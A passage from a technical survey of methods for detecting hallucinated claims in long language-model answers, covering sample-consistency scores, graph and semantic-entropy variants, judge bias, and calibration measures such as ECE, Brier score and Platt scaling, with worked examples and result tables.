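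NLI came close to the prompt method on the first test with much less computation, but it did no better than BERTScore on major errors. Counting rare words takes almost no computation and still beat GPT-3's average token probability at finding false sentences. It did not beat the probability of the sentence's least likely token, which scored 87.51.

Manakul and colleagues also replaced the 20 samples with the real first paragraph of the subject's Wikipedia article and kept the same judges. With the prompt method, the passage correlation rose from 78.3 to 85.9 and the score on major errors from 53.19 to 65.26, but the score on false sentences barely changed (93.59). So the model's own samples were nearly as useful as a reference text for finding sentences with any kind of error, but clearly worse for finding serious ones. One paragraph can't confirm or refute every claim in a passage, so a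 full reference would probably have widened the gap.

### LUQ and longer answers

Zhang and colleagues' LUQ applied the NLI version to answers of 200 to 300 words from six models. One of their examples is an answer about Ramesses IV of Egypt. The samples agree that he was the third pharaoh of the 20th Dynasty, but they give different dates for his reign. Comparing whole answers would hide this, so LUQ compares each sentence with each sample, using the contrasted ratio. It then lets every answer take a turn as the main response. If $C(r_i)$ is the average support that the other answers give to the sentences of answer $r_i$, the uncertainty of a question with $n+1$ answers is

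$$U = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=0}^{n}\bigl(1 - C(r_i)\bigr)$$

This is one number for the question as a whole, though the sentence scores inside it also work on their own.

Zhang and colleagues say they preferred the probability of entailment to that of contradiction because a sample that doesn't contradict a sentence may be irrelevant to it. That is a good reason to use $p_e$, but their formula doesn't solve the problem. It drops the neutral class, so the remaining two probabilities add up to 1, and LUQ's support for a sentence is exactly 1 minus SelfCheckGPT's contradiction score. An irrelevant sample can still score 0.67 under either method.

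LUQ nevertheless did somewhat better in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The correlation between uncertainty and factual accuracy was −0.60 for GPT-4 and between −0.71 and −0.85 for the other five models (−1 would be perfect). The correlations for SelfCheckGPT's NLI version were 0.01 to 0.07 weaker for all six, though it did better on two models when they compared rankings instead. Since both methods score a sentence the same way, the improvement most likely comes from averaging over all the answers, which gives a steadier estimate of the model's uncertainty about the subject. Averaging wouldn't necessarily help to find the false claim in a particular answer.

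The result for GPT-4 may be weaker because GPT-4 declined about a quarter of the questions about rarely mentioned people and 30% of those about the most obscure, which left few highly uncertain answers for LUQ to detect. The automatic grading doesn't seem to have distorted the results much. On 50 passages by Yi-34B-Chat, the correlation was −0.73 with automatic grades and −0.69 with human ones.

### Judges that use their own knowledge

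Even simple yes/no judgements are not very repeatable from one model to another. Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 and ChatGPT judge the same 7,632 pairs of sentence and sample, and the two models disagreed on 1,405 (18%). The same model said yes in almost three quarters of these disagreements, so it was the more lenient judge.

Errors that are independent from one sample to the next do limited harm. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of supporting samples and wrongly accepts 10% of the others. If a share $s$ of the samples really supports a claim, the expected score is

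$$0.9s + 0.1(1-s) = 0.1 + 0.8s$$

The scores span a narrower range, but their ranking stays the same on average, and recalibration can correct the range. Errors that push every verdict on a claim in the same direction are worse, because drawing more samples doesn't remove them. A judge makes these errors when it relies on prior knowledge of the subject instead of reading the sample.

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen language models were given a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. The reference was then replaced with a wrong answer. A judge that follows the text should do as well as it did with the original reference, accepting candidates that match the new one and rejecting the rest. The table shows accuracy in percent on SciQ,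 a set of science questions. Random swaps used an unrelated answer of the same type, and plausible swaps used a believable wrong one.

| Judge | Random swap: before | Random swap: after | Plausible swap: before | Plausible swap: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 99.1 | 77.1 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 91.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen 3 30B, with reasoning | 99.0 | 85.2 | 99.2 | 95.7 |
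| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 99.4 | 98.1 |

The judges' typical mistake was to reject a candidate that plainly matched the reference, because both were factually wrong. Accuracy barely fell when the substituted answer matched the judge's own answer, which suggests that the judges could do the task but that their own answers interfered. Larger models were not reliably better, and neither worked examples nor more detailed instructions solved the problem. An instruction to ignore outside knowledge is therefore worth including but isn't enough.

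Plausible swaps are closer to self-evaluation, since a model's wrong guesses are usually believable. SciQ was also the hardest of the four question sets. On the other three, GPT-4o lost 8 to 13 points with plausible swaps, while GPT-5 lost at most 1.2. *Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o leaned towards its own knowledge as a judge, but warns that the newer GPT-5.2 may be even more biased. It bases this warning on how GPT-5.2 handled conflicting information in other tasks, whereas Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5 as a judge and found little bias. This bias is probably small for a recent reasoning model.

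### A judge that shares the generator's mistakes

The same model often writes the answers and judges them, as in Wang and colleagues' self-endorsement method. This is convenient and can work. With four samples, GPT-3 judging its own text reached a passage correlation of 73.1, compared with 76.5 when ChatGPT was the judge.

A model that judges its own samples may repeat the error that produced the claim. Suppose Ada Morrow was born in York, but the model gives Leeds a higher probability. As the judge, it might accept "grew up in Leeds" as support for the claim that she was born there, and even count sample 5, which doesn't mention her birth. The score would rise from 0.4 to 0.8 with no change in the samples. It would then mostly measure the probability the model assigns to the claim, which P(True) measures with a single prompt.

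A stronger judge from another company can make the opposite mistake, using its own knowledge to reject a false claim that the samples support. The scores may then be better at finding errors, but they no longer measure the first model's consistency, and any gain will be smallest on obscure subjects about which neither model has knowledge. A small NLI model or AlignScore probably has less knowledge of its own to use. Lee and colleagues' swap can also test any judge. Replacing "Leeds" with "Hull" in both a claim and a supporting sample should leave the verdict unchanged, while replacing it in only one should flip the verdict.

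### Dates, numbers and degrees of precision

The judge needs to be strict about small differences in dates and numbers. If five samples give Morrow's birth year as 1930, 1931, 1931, 1932 and 1933, the claim "born in 1931" should score 0.4. A judge that accepts nearby years would give it 1.0. Similarity-based methods are especially prone to this error.

Support is harder to judge when the claim and the sample differ in precision. One claim in Liu and Wu's data is that H. G. Wells published over 50 books. A sample that calls him a prolific writer is compatible with this claim but doesn't entail it. A sample that credits him with "about fifty books" comes closer but doesn't entail it either. The judge in *Verifiable by Construction* has to separate these cases. The claim adds a detail that is missing from the first sample, and it overstates the number in the second. Both count as non-support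 under a yes/no prompt. Separate labels would show whether a low score comes from an exaggerated number or from a detail missing from the other answers.

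## Turning support into a probability

The judging step gives each claim one verdict or probability per sample, and these must then be combined into a single number. Most versions of the method average them. More elaborate versions also involve using the links between claims, asking new questions, or showing the samples to the model, but in the largest comparison so far, these additions gave little or no improvement over a plain average.

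### Three averages for one claim

Two of the five samples support the claim "Ada Morrow was born in Leeds in 1931", which gives the usual consistency score of 0.4. Dropping the two samples that don't settle the claim raises the score to 0.67. Counting all four samples that don't contradict the claim raises it to 0.8. A reader could easily take 0.8 for strong support, although two of those four samples don't give a birthplace.

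### Sampling error and smoothing

If a claim's frequency is 0.4 across five samples, the standard error is about 0.22. With 20 samples it is about 0.11, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. A score of 0.4 from five samples could easily come from a model that supports the claim in one fifth or three fifths of its answers.

The formula breaks down at the extremes. If all five samples support a claim, the estimated standard error is zero, as if five samples had settled the matter. A common remedy is to add one imaginary supporting sample and one imaginary non-supporting sample. With $s$ supporting samples out of $n$, the smoothed estimate is

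$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

For the Morrow claim this is 3/7, or 0.43. Five supporting samples out of five give 0.86 instead of 1, and 20 out of 20 give 0.95. The formula follows from assuming that every frequency between 0 and 1 was equally likely before sampling. On the same assumption, if two samples out of five support a claim, there is a 95% probability that the model's true frequency lies between 0.12 and 0.78.

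Smoothing can change the ranking of claims only when they have different numbers of samples, as happens when a program drops the samples that don't address a claim. Without smoothing, if only one sample addresses a claim and supports it, the claim scores 1.0 and outranks a claim that nine out of ten samples support. With smoothing, the first claim scores 0.67 and the second 0.83, so the second ranks higher. A claim that no sample addresses gets 0.5 instead of an undefined score (zero divided by zero), though 0.5 is probably still too high for a detail that appears in only one answer.

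All these figures describe uncertainty about how often the model makes a claim, not about whether the claim is true. With 10,000 samples, the standard error would be 0.005, and we would know almost exactly how often the model gives Leeds as Ada Morrow's birthplace, but we still wouldn't know whether she was born there.

### Linking claims and samples in a graph

A plain average gives every sample equal weight, but some samples may be more trustworthy than others. One sign of a sample's trustworthiness is how much its other claims agree with the other samples. *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) develops a family of scores that use this information.

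One method starts with a response sampled at temperature 0 and several sampled at temperature 1. A language model splits five of the responses into claims and merges the lists one at a time, adding a claim only if the combined list doesn't already entail it. The responses and claims become nodes in a graph, with a line between a response and a claim if the response entails the claim. Each claim's score is its *centrality*, a measure of how well connected its node is.

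The simplest centrality is *degree*, the number of lines attached to a node. Divided by the number of responses, it is the ordinary consistency score. (The main response counts as one of the responses here, so the Morrow claim would score 3/6.) *Closeness* also takes indirect connections into account. If the graph has $|V|$ nodes and $d(v,u)$ is the number of lines on the shortest path between nodes $v$ and $u$, the closeness of $v$ in a connected graph is

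$$C(v) = \frac{|V|-1}{\sum_{u} d(v,u)}$$

Suppose that the five Morrow samples contain the following claims, and leave out the main response and everything else.

| Claim | Samples that entail it |
|---|---|
| Born in Leeds in 1931 | 1, 2 |
| Joined Harland Chemicals in 1952 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Won the society's medal in 1962 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Spent a year in Cairo | 4, 5 |

The claims about Leeds and Cairo each have two supporting samples, so they have the same consistency score. The Leeds claim is one step each from samples 1 and 2, two each from the Harland and medal claims, three each from samples 3 and 4, four from the Cairo claim and five from sample 5. These distances add up to 21 and the graph has eight other nodes, so the closeness is 8/21, or 0.38. For the Cairo claim, the distances add up to 23 and the closeness is 0.35. The Leeds claim ranks higher because its supporting samples share more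 claims with the other samples.

Jiang and colleagues tested several centralities on claims about 100 people and 100 subjects from PopQA, a set of questions on varied topics. GPT-4 Turbo graded the claims against Wikipedia. The table gives the AUROC on the biographies, with ten responses in each graph.

| Score | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), without samples | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.580 |
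| Verbalized confidence | 0.748 | 0.701 | 0.675 |
| Share of supporting responses | 0.852 | 0.839 | 0.829 |
| Share plus verbalized confidence | 0.879 | 0.838 | 0.833 |
| PageRank | 0.853 | 0.801 | 0.764 |
| Closeness | 0.898 | 0.855 | 0.867 |

Closeness was best for all three models, and also on PopQA, where it scored between 0.78 and 0.81, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for the plain share. The other centralities, such as PageRank (how often a random walk along the lines would visit a node), were mostly worse than the plain share. So the graph helps only with the right centrality measure, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell in advance which one would work.

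They explain why closeness works by showing that false claims tended to be farther from other claims in the graph. But closeness also breaks ties. With five responses and yes/no verdicts, the plain share can take only five values, which gives many true and false claims the same score, while closeness takes many values. If breaking ties is part of the benefit, the advantage should shrink as responses are added, and it did, from an average of 4.3 points of AUROC with five responses to 3.0 with ten. On a third dataset, Natural Questions, closeness and the plain share stayed within about one point of each other, although the automatic grading was less reliable there.

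A later method, *SeSE* (2025), replaces these centralities with a measure from information theory that uses more of the graph's structure. It outperformed all four centralities it was compared with, including closeness. But all graph scores share a weakness. A false claim that the model generates repeatedly becomes central for the same reason a true one does, as *GRACE* (2026) points out.

### Turning each claim into a question

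In the question route, as in *IUQ*, a program asks the model about each claim directly. It might ask several times where Morrow was born and measure how much the answers vary. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024, *Nature*) presents the best-known version.

They target what they call *confabulations*, statements that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a run with a different random seed could have produced something else. They explicitly exclude errors that the model makes consistently, such as common misconceptions learned from the training data.

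The measure of variation is *semantic entropy*. A program first groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers in the same group if each entails the other. If $P(c)$ is the probability of group $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_c P(c)\,\ln P(c)$$

Semantic entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread over more groups of different meaning. The full version computes each group's probability, $P(c)$, from token probabilities. A *discrete* version uses the share of answers in each group instead, so it works with any chatbot. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well.

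On questions with sentence-length answers, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping the answers and 0.698 for P(True). The models were early versions of Llama, Falcon and Mistral, so the comparison between methods is more relevant today than the values.

For biographies, a language model first splits the text into claims and writes six questions for each claim that the claim might answer. The questions keep the new samples on the same topic as the claim. If the model simply resampled a sentence, it might write about the person's family the first time and their profession the next, which would show only that it has no fixed order for the facts. Given the text before the claim, the original model then gives three short answers to each question. The program computes the entropy of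 those three answers together with the original claim, and averages it over the six questions. If more than half the answers to a question are that the information is unknown or unavailable, the program assigns the maximum uncertainty.

Suppose one question is "Where was Ada Morrow born?" and the three answers are Leeds, Leeds and York. With the original claim, three of the four statements say Leeds and one says York, so the entropy is

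$$-(0.75 \ln 0.75 + 0.25 \ln 0.25) = 0.56$$

If a second question is about her year of birth and every answer is 1931, its entropy is zero, and the average over the two questions is 0.28. Four different answers to one question would give the maximum entropy of $\ln 4$, or 1.39.

This score has a flaw as a check on a particular claim, because entropy measures how much the answers vary, not whether they agree with the claim. In the first case, two of the three new answers support the claim. If all three were York, none would support it, but the four statements would still split three to one and the entropy would still be 0.56.

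Four statements are also very few for estimating entropy, which small samples tend to underestimate. If the model were guessing evenly among 365 birthdays, the true entropy would be 5.9, but four statements can give an estimate of at most 1.39. *SENECA* (2026) notes that no entropy estimator is unbiased in general. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) treats the entropy as uncertain and estimates its mean and variance, so a program can distinguish a well-established value from one based on a few answers. The underestimation matters less for ranking claims than for interpreting the numbers, since a model that guesses will usually still produce several different answers.

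Farquhar and colleagues tested the procedure on biographies that GPT-4 wrote about 21 people with Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. They labelled 150 claims by hand and found 45 false. Discrete semantic entropy separated true from false claims better than P(True) or asking the model whether a claim was likely to be true. They didn't test the more obvious alternative of comparing each claim with other complete biographies. With only 45 false claims, the test couldn't have detected a small difference between methods.

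### Showing the model its own samples

For P(True), the model normally judges one proposed answer in isolation. Kadavath and colleagues also tried first showing the model five answers that it had generated at temperature 1, including the one under test. The prompt lists these as "brainstormed ideas". In one example, the question is who was the third president of the United States, and the ideas are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington. The model is then asked whether the proposed answer, Monroe, is true or false.

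From the samples, the model can see how often each answer came up and compare the proposed answer with specific alternatives. The comparison can matter more than the count. In another worked example, the model must complete "I shot the ____ and it went swish", and the five samples are gun, bullet, arrow, basketball and rifle. Each appears once, so counting can't separate them, but anyone who sees "basketball" on the list can tell that "gun" is wrong.

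Showing the model the samples clearly improved its judgements on short answers such as trivia and arithmetic. It helped less with programs and written-out solutions to mathematics problems. The best results came from combining the samples with 20 worked examples. All these results are for base models with up to 52 billion parameters, and Kadavath and colleagues warned that the method might not work as well after further training.

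Farquhar and colleagues adapted this version to biographies. For each claim, they gave GPT-4 a question, the newly sampled answers and the original answer, and asked whether the original was true. GPT-4 didn't provide token probabilities at the time, so they ran the prompt ten times and used the share of "yes" answers instead. This method did worse overall than semantic entropy, but slightly better once the most doubtful fifth of the claims was excluded.

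P(True) may have become more competitive since then. Farquhar and colleagues found that it seemed to improve with model size, and in Jiang and colleagues' biography test, GPT-4 did much better with it than GPT-3.5. Neither study included a recent model.

*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) has the model write alternatives that conflict with the claim, such as "Ada Morrow was born in York in 1931", because random samples may all repeat the same answer and leave nothing to compare. The method then weighs the model's confidence in the claim against its confidence in the alternatives. If the model is highly confident in both birthplaces, its confidence in Leeds is little evidence that Leeds is right. An NLI model checks that the alternatives conflict with the claim and don't repeat one another.

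### The methods on the same answers

Bouchard and colleagues compared most of these methods on the same answers. Five models wrote 500 biographies each and answered 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For each prompt, the researchers drew ten samples in addition to the main response. They tested three ways of scoring claims:

- **Direct comparison** judges each claim against each whole sample with an NLI model and averages the results.
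- **Graph scores** use five kinds of centrality, including closeness and PageRank.
- **Question scores** turn each claim into one question, have the model answer it six times, and measure how well the answers agree.

The table gives the AUROC of the best variant of each. The last column is the best result for whole sentences.

| Question set and model | Direct comparison | Graph | Questions | Sentences |
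|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biographies** | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.654 | 0.678 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.755 | 0.759 | 0.644 | 0.694 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.774 | 0.783 | 0.623 | 0.695 |
| GPT-4o | 0.724 | 0.727 | 0.618 | 0.652 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.634 | 0.716 |
| **Science and geography** | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.671 | 0.673 | 0.590 | 0.596 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.669 | 0.670 | 0.557 | 0.573 |
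| GPT-4o mini | 0.718 | 0.716 | 0.582 | 0.670 |
| GPT-4o | 0.703 | 0.704 | 0.555 | 0.633 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.672 | 0.664 | 0.578 | 0.626 |

Direct comparison was never more than 0.009 behind the best method. Graph scores were ahead in eight of the ten rows, but the graph column had an advantage because it shows whichever of the five centralities did best in each row. The best centrality varied between rows, while the best variant of direct comparison was always the average entailment probability. Direct comparison also had the highest area under the precision–recall curve in all ten rows.

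This is a much smaller advantage for graphs than Jiang and colleagues found. One likely reason is that they averaged yes/no verdicts, which produce many ties, whereas Bouchard and colleagues averaged probabilities, which produce few. If closeness helps partly by breaking ties, it helps less when ties are rare. Jiang and colleagues also scored the claims from all the responses they had split, including details that appeared in only one response, so the two tests may not have been equally hard.

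The graph also takes more computation to build. With ten samples, direct comparison takes 11 extra language-model calls per answer, ten to draw the samples and one to split the main response. The graph takes 31, because the program also has to split every sample and merge the lists. It also needs about three times as many NLI comparisons. The question route takes about 176 calls for an answer with 25 claims. The graph's extra computation is hard to justify for a gain of less than 0.01.

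The comparison also gives cleaner evidence on how to treat samples that don't mention a claim. *Atomic Calibration* had found that they should count against the claim, but used different prompts for the two scores. Bouchard and colleagues computed all three NLI formulas from the same model outputs. On biographies, the average AUROC was 0.77 for the entailment probability, 0.74 for the contrasted ratio and 0.69 for non-contradiction. On science and geography, the figures were 0.69, 0.67 and 0.64. Non-contradiction, which gives full credit to samples that don't mention the claim, scored lowest on both sets.

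The best claim score beat the best sentence score for every model on both question sets, partly because one wrong detail makes a whole sentence false. No method was clearly best for sentences.

Verbalized confidence reached between 0.58 and 0.69. Going from one sample to three raised the AUROC of direct comparison by 0.05 to 0.07, and going beyond five usually added less than 0.01.

### Why the questions did badly

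Bouchard and colleagues blame the questions. Many small claims, like the one about Katherine Ryan's acting, are hard to turn into a question with exactly one right answer, and the program counts the varied answers as uncertainty. The full sentence lists all her professions, so the question "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?" has one complete answer. Consistent with this explanation, the question route's average AUROC on biographies was higher for sentences (0.67) than for claims (0.63), although sentences are normally harder to judge. Each sentence also had two questions instead of one, which may explain some of the difference.

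Kadavath and colleagues had found the same problem in programming tasks. They used the variety of a model's solutions to predict which tasks it could solve. The predictions got worse as the models got larger, because the larger models often wrote several different correct programs.

The scoring formula probably contributed too. The version that Bouchard and colleagues tested compares the answers only with one another, not with the claim. If the main response says Leeds and the model then answers York six times, the false claim gets a perfect score. Comparing each answer with the claim would fix this, but they didn't test that variant.

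These results don't necessarily contradict those of Farquhar and colleagues, whose claims were larger. Their biographies averaged 442 characters and contained about seven claims each. The biographies in the newer study were not much longer but contained more than 20. Farquhar and colleagues also asked six questions per claim instead of one and included the original claim in the calculation. Asking questions may therefore work reasonably well for larger claims, but it takes much more computation. For small claims, it is best used only when the other samples don't mention the claim.

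### Good rankings with poor probabilities

Bouchard and colleagues found that the average entailment probability had calibration errors of 0.10 to 0.15 on biographies and 0.14 to 0.17 on science and geography. Closeness had similar errors, from 0.09 to 0.21 across both sets.

PageRank had calibration errors between 0.63 and 0.78, although it ranked claims at least as well as closeness did for every model on the science and geography questions. PageRank values add up to 1 over all the nodes in the graph, so in a graph with dozens of claims, each claim gets a value close to zero. The calibration error is then almost the same as the share of claims that are correct. For GPT-4o's biographies, 79% of the claims were correct and the error was 0.78. Raw PageRank values are therefore not usable as probabilities, but a function fitted on labelled claims could convert them.

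For Llama 4 on science and geography, verbalized confidence had a lower calibration error than the entailment probability (0.06 against 0.17) but ranked the claims less well (0.63 against 0.67). For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same questions, the calibration error of verbalized confidence was 0.28. A method's calibration on one model therefore does little to predict its calibration on another.

Filtering requires only a ranking. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 0.72 to about 0.90. Of every 100 original claims, 72 were correct, and of the 50 that remained after filtering, about 45 were correct. The filter therefore removed about 23 of the 28 false claims, but more than half of the claims it removed, about 27 of 50, were correct.

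### One score for a whole answer

Some uses need a single score for the whole answer, for example to decide whether a person should check it. The mean of the claims' scores is the obvious choice, but the minimum seems more cautious because one bad claim can make an answer harmful.

Bouchard and colleagues compared the mean and the minimum with the share of claims in each answer that were correct. Using the minimum instead of the mean lowered the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. Long answers nearly always contain some claim that the samples don't support, if only because it is an optional detail that they leave out. If each claim had a 10% chance of scoring close to zero, independently of the others, 93% of answers with 25 claims would contain at least one such claim. The minimum would then be near zero for almost every answer and would hardly distinguish between them. The minimum still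 makes sense when any unsupported claim is a reason to check the answer, as in medicine. Two compromises, the geometric mean and an average weighted by rank, beat the plain mean in only about a fifth of cases. *AGSC* (2026) instead groups the parts of an answer by meaning and averages the uncertainty within each group before combining the groups.

The best score for whole answers depended heavily on the question set. The table gives each score's correlation with the share of correct claims, averaged over the five models.

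| Score for the whole answer | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Mean entailment probability | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Mean closeness | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| Mean non-contradiction | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Mean agreement on questions (non-contradiction) | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| BERTScore between whole answers | 0.59 | 0.02 |

On biographies, the methods that ranked claims best also ranked answers best, but on science and geography, two methods that were weak on individual claims ranked answers best. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that noise in the claims' scores may build up when the scores are averaged.

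Another possible reason is that both of the better methods ignore omissions. Within one answer, a claim that few samples mention is more likely to be false, so counting omissions helps. Across answers, however, the number of omissions also depends on how much there is to say about the subject. Ten answers about iron can each give different correct facts, which makes the mean entailment probability low. When answers about a little-known person vary widely, the model is more likely to be inventing things. If this is right, the mean entailment probability can be used to compare answers about similar subjects, but a low score for a broad topic may reflect the topic's breadth more than the answer's accuracy.

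## Measuring and repairing calibration

A consistency score measures how often the samples support a claim. A score of 0.4 can be read as a 40% chance that the claim is true only if about 40% of claims with similar scores are true, which has to be checked by labelling many such claims as true or false. If the share of true claims differs from the score, a simple function fitted on the labelled claims can often correct the score.

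### Reliability diagrams and error measures

The usual way to show calibration is a *reliability diagram*, which groups claims into bins by score (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and plots the share of true claims in each bin against the bin's average score. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence. Finlay and colleagues leave out bins with fewer than ten answers because the share of correct answers in such a small bin is mostly noise.

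Two measures condense the diagram into one number. Suppose that bin $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $n$ claims, that their average score is $\bar{s}_b$, and that a share $a_b$ of them is true. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between the two, and *average squared calibration error* (ASCE) is the average squared gap:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert a_b - \bar{s}_b\rvert \qquad\qquad \text{ASCE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,(a_b - \bar{s}_b)^2$$

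The square root of the ASCE is on the same scale as the ECE, so an ASCE of 0.04 corresponds to a typical gap of 0.2.

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It compares each claim's score $s_i$ with its label $y_i$, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for all three. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. If all the claims in each bin have the same score, the Brier score equals the ASCE plus the average of $a_b(1-a_b)$ over the claims. Perfect recalibration would remove the ASCE term and leave the other.

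### An example with twenty claims

Suppose six of ten claims that score 0.8 are true, and four of another ten that score 0.2 are true. The scores are too extreme in both directions. The first row of the table shows the original scores, the second shows the same claims with 0.8 changed to 0.6 and 0.2 changed to 0.4, and the third shows them all with a score of 0.5.

| Scores | ECE | ASCE | Brier | AUROC |
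|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 for all | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the original scores, both bins are off by 0.2, so the ECE is 0.20. For the Brier score, twelve claims are 0.2 away from their label and eight are 0.8 away, which gives $(12 \times 0.04 + 8 \times 0.64)/20 = 0.28$. For the AUROC, there are 100 pairs of one true and one false claim. The true claim scores higher in 36 pairs, lower in 16 and the same in 48. Ties count half, so the AUROC is $(36 + 24)/100 = 0.60$.

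Changing the scores to 0.6 and 0.4 reduces the ECE to zero. The AUROC stays at 0.60 because the order of the claims hasn't changed. Giving every claim a score of 0.5 also produces an ECE of zero, but it doesn't help identify which claims to doubt. The Brier scores of the two cases differ by only 0.01 because the original ranking was weak.

### How a calibration error can mislead

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. The twenty claims have an average score of 0.5 and half of them are true, so putting them all in one bin would lower the ECE of the original scores from 0.20 to zero. Averaging the scores over a whole answer has a similar effect, because scores that are too high and scores that are too low cancel out. In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, the calibration error of agreement on Llama 3 8B's biographies was 0.100 for single claims but 0.056 for answer averages.

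Small bins create the opposite problem. If the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 were exactly right and we tested each on ten new claims, chance alone would produce an average ECE of about 0.12. The zero in the table is misleadingly low because the same twenty claims were used both to set the new scores and to test them. A fair test needs new claims, with enough in each bin to keep the error from chance small.

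The proportion of true claims also affects how a Brier score should be read. If 80% of claims are true, giving every claim a score of 0.8 yields a Brier score of 0.16 without distinguishing true claims from false ones. A Brier score of 0.15 on the same data would be only a slight improvement.

### Where the truth labels come from

All these measures require knowing which claims are true. Checking by hand is slow, so most studies automate it as FActScore does. A search program finds passages about the subject in Wikipedia, and a language model judges whether they support each claim. Liu and Wu used Llama 2 7B to split text into claims and judge them, with a copy of Wikipedia from April 2023, and combined its verdicts with estimates from a second kind of model. *Atomic Calibration* used GPT-4o for both tasks and added evidence from Google Search. Its researchers compared GPT-4o's work with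 their own on 30 samples and found an error rate of 6.4%, counting both badly split claims and wrong verdicts.

Random errors in the labels make a well-calibrated score look too extreme. Suppose 6% of labels are wrong, and true and false claims are equally likely to be mislabeled. A group of claims that is really 95% true will then appear to be about 90% true, and a group that is really 5% true will appear to be about 10% true. A group at 50% won't change.

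Gaps in Wikipedia bias the labels toward false, because a true claim that no page mentions counts as false. If Wikipedia omits a fifth of the true claims, a group of claims that is 90% true will appear 72% true. A recalibration function fitted on those labels would turn a correct 0.9 into 0.72. The new number would be well calibrated as the probability that Wikipedia supports the claim, but most users want to know the probability that the claim is true.

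Minor details missing from Wikipedia are probably missing from most of the model's samples too. A true claim about such a detail then gets a low score and the label "false", so the low score looks correct. This could make agreement between samples look better at ranking claims than it is, particularly for obscure people with short pages.

Liu and Wu's setup carries a further risk because Llama 2 7B helped to grade its own biographies. It was given Wikipedia passages, but language models acting as judges sometimes rely on what they learned in training instead. A single error learned in training could then produce a false claim, support for it in the samples and a label of "true".

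### Histogram binning and Platt scaling

*Histogram binning* is the most direct repair. A program sorts the labelled claims into bins and replaces every score in a bin with the share of its claims that are true. In the example, 0.8 becomes 0.6 and 0.2 becomes 0.4. The method makes no assumption about how the scores are wrong, but every bin needs enough labels. Estimating a share of 0.9 with a standard error of 0.03 takes 100 claims, so five such bins need 500. The two postgraduates who took ten hours to check about 120 claims would need more than 40 hours to check that many. Even more labels are needed in practice, because claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together.

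*Platt scaling* fits a smooth S-shaped curve instead:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta s)}}$$

Here $s$ is the raw score and $p$ the recalibrated probability. The program chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to maximize the probability of the labels. In the example, $\alpha = -0.68$ and $\beta = 1.35$ turn 0.8 into 0.6 and 0.2 into 0.4. The curve also recalibrates scores that none of the labelled claims had; for example, a raw score of 1 becomes 0.66.

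Platt scaling usually needs fewer labels than histogram binning because it estimates only two numbers. It also leaves the ranking unchanged as long as $\beta$ is positive, whereas histogram binning gives all the claims in a bin the same value and can reverse the order of two bins. However, some error remains after Platt scaling if the true relationship isn't S-shaped.

### Liu and Wu's biographies

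Liu and Wu ran the most detailed test of these repairs on claims from long answers. They took the names of 8,541 people from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and had two small and now old models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct, write a biography of each person. Llama's biographies contained 206,620 claims and Mistral's contained 297,714.

To score the claims, each model wrote four more biographies of every person ($M = 4$). For each claim under test, BM25 retrieved the five most similar claims from each new biography ($K = 5$), and AlignScore checked whether they supported it. Liu and Wu then fitted the recalibration functions on 80% of the people, tested them on the other 20%, and averaged the results over ten random splits. Splitting by person prevented claims from one biography from appearing in both the fitting and test sets.

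The table compares Llama's results for agreement with those for two scores that each take a single prompt. For verbalized confidence, the model rated each claim from 1 to 5. For P(True), it answered "True" or "False" and was told to answer "False" if unsure, which probably lowered the raw probabilities.

| Score | ASCE before recalibration | Brier score after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.32 | 0.152 |
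| P(True) | 0.12 | 0.157 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.02 | 0.161 |

Raw agreement was by far the worst of the three scores as a probability, with a typical gap of 0.57, but it had the best Brier score after Platt scaling. A large raw error is therefore no reason to reject a score if labels are available to correct it. But the final differences are small, and agreement no longer had the best Brier score under histogram binning, where it scored 0.169.

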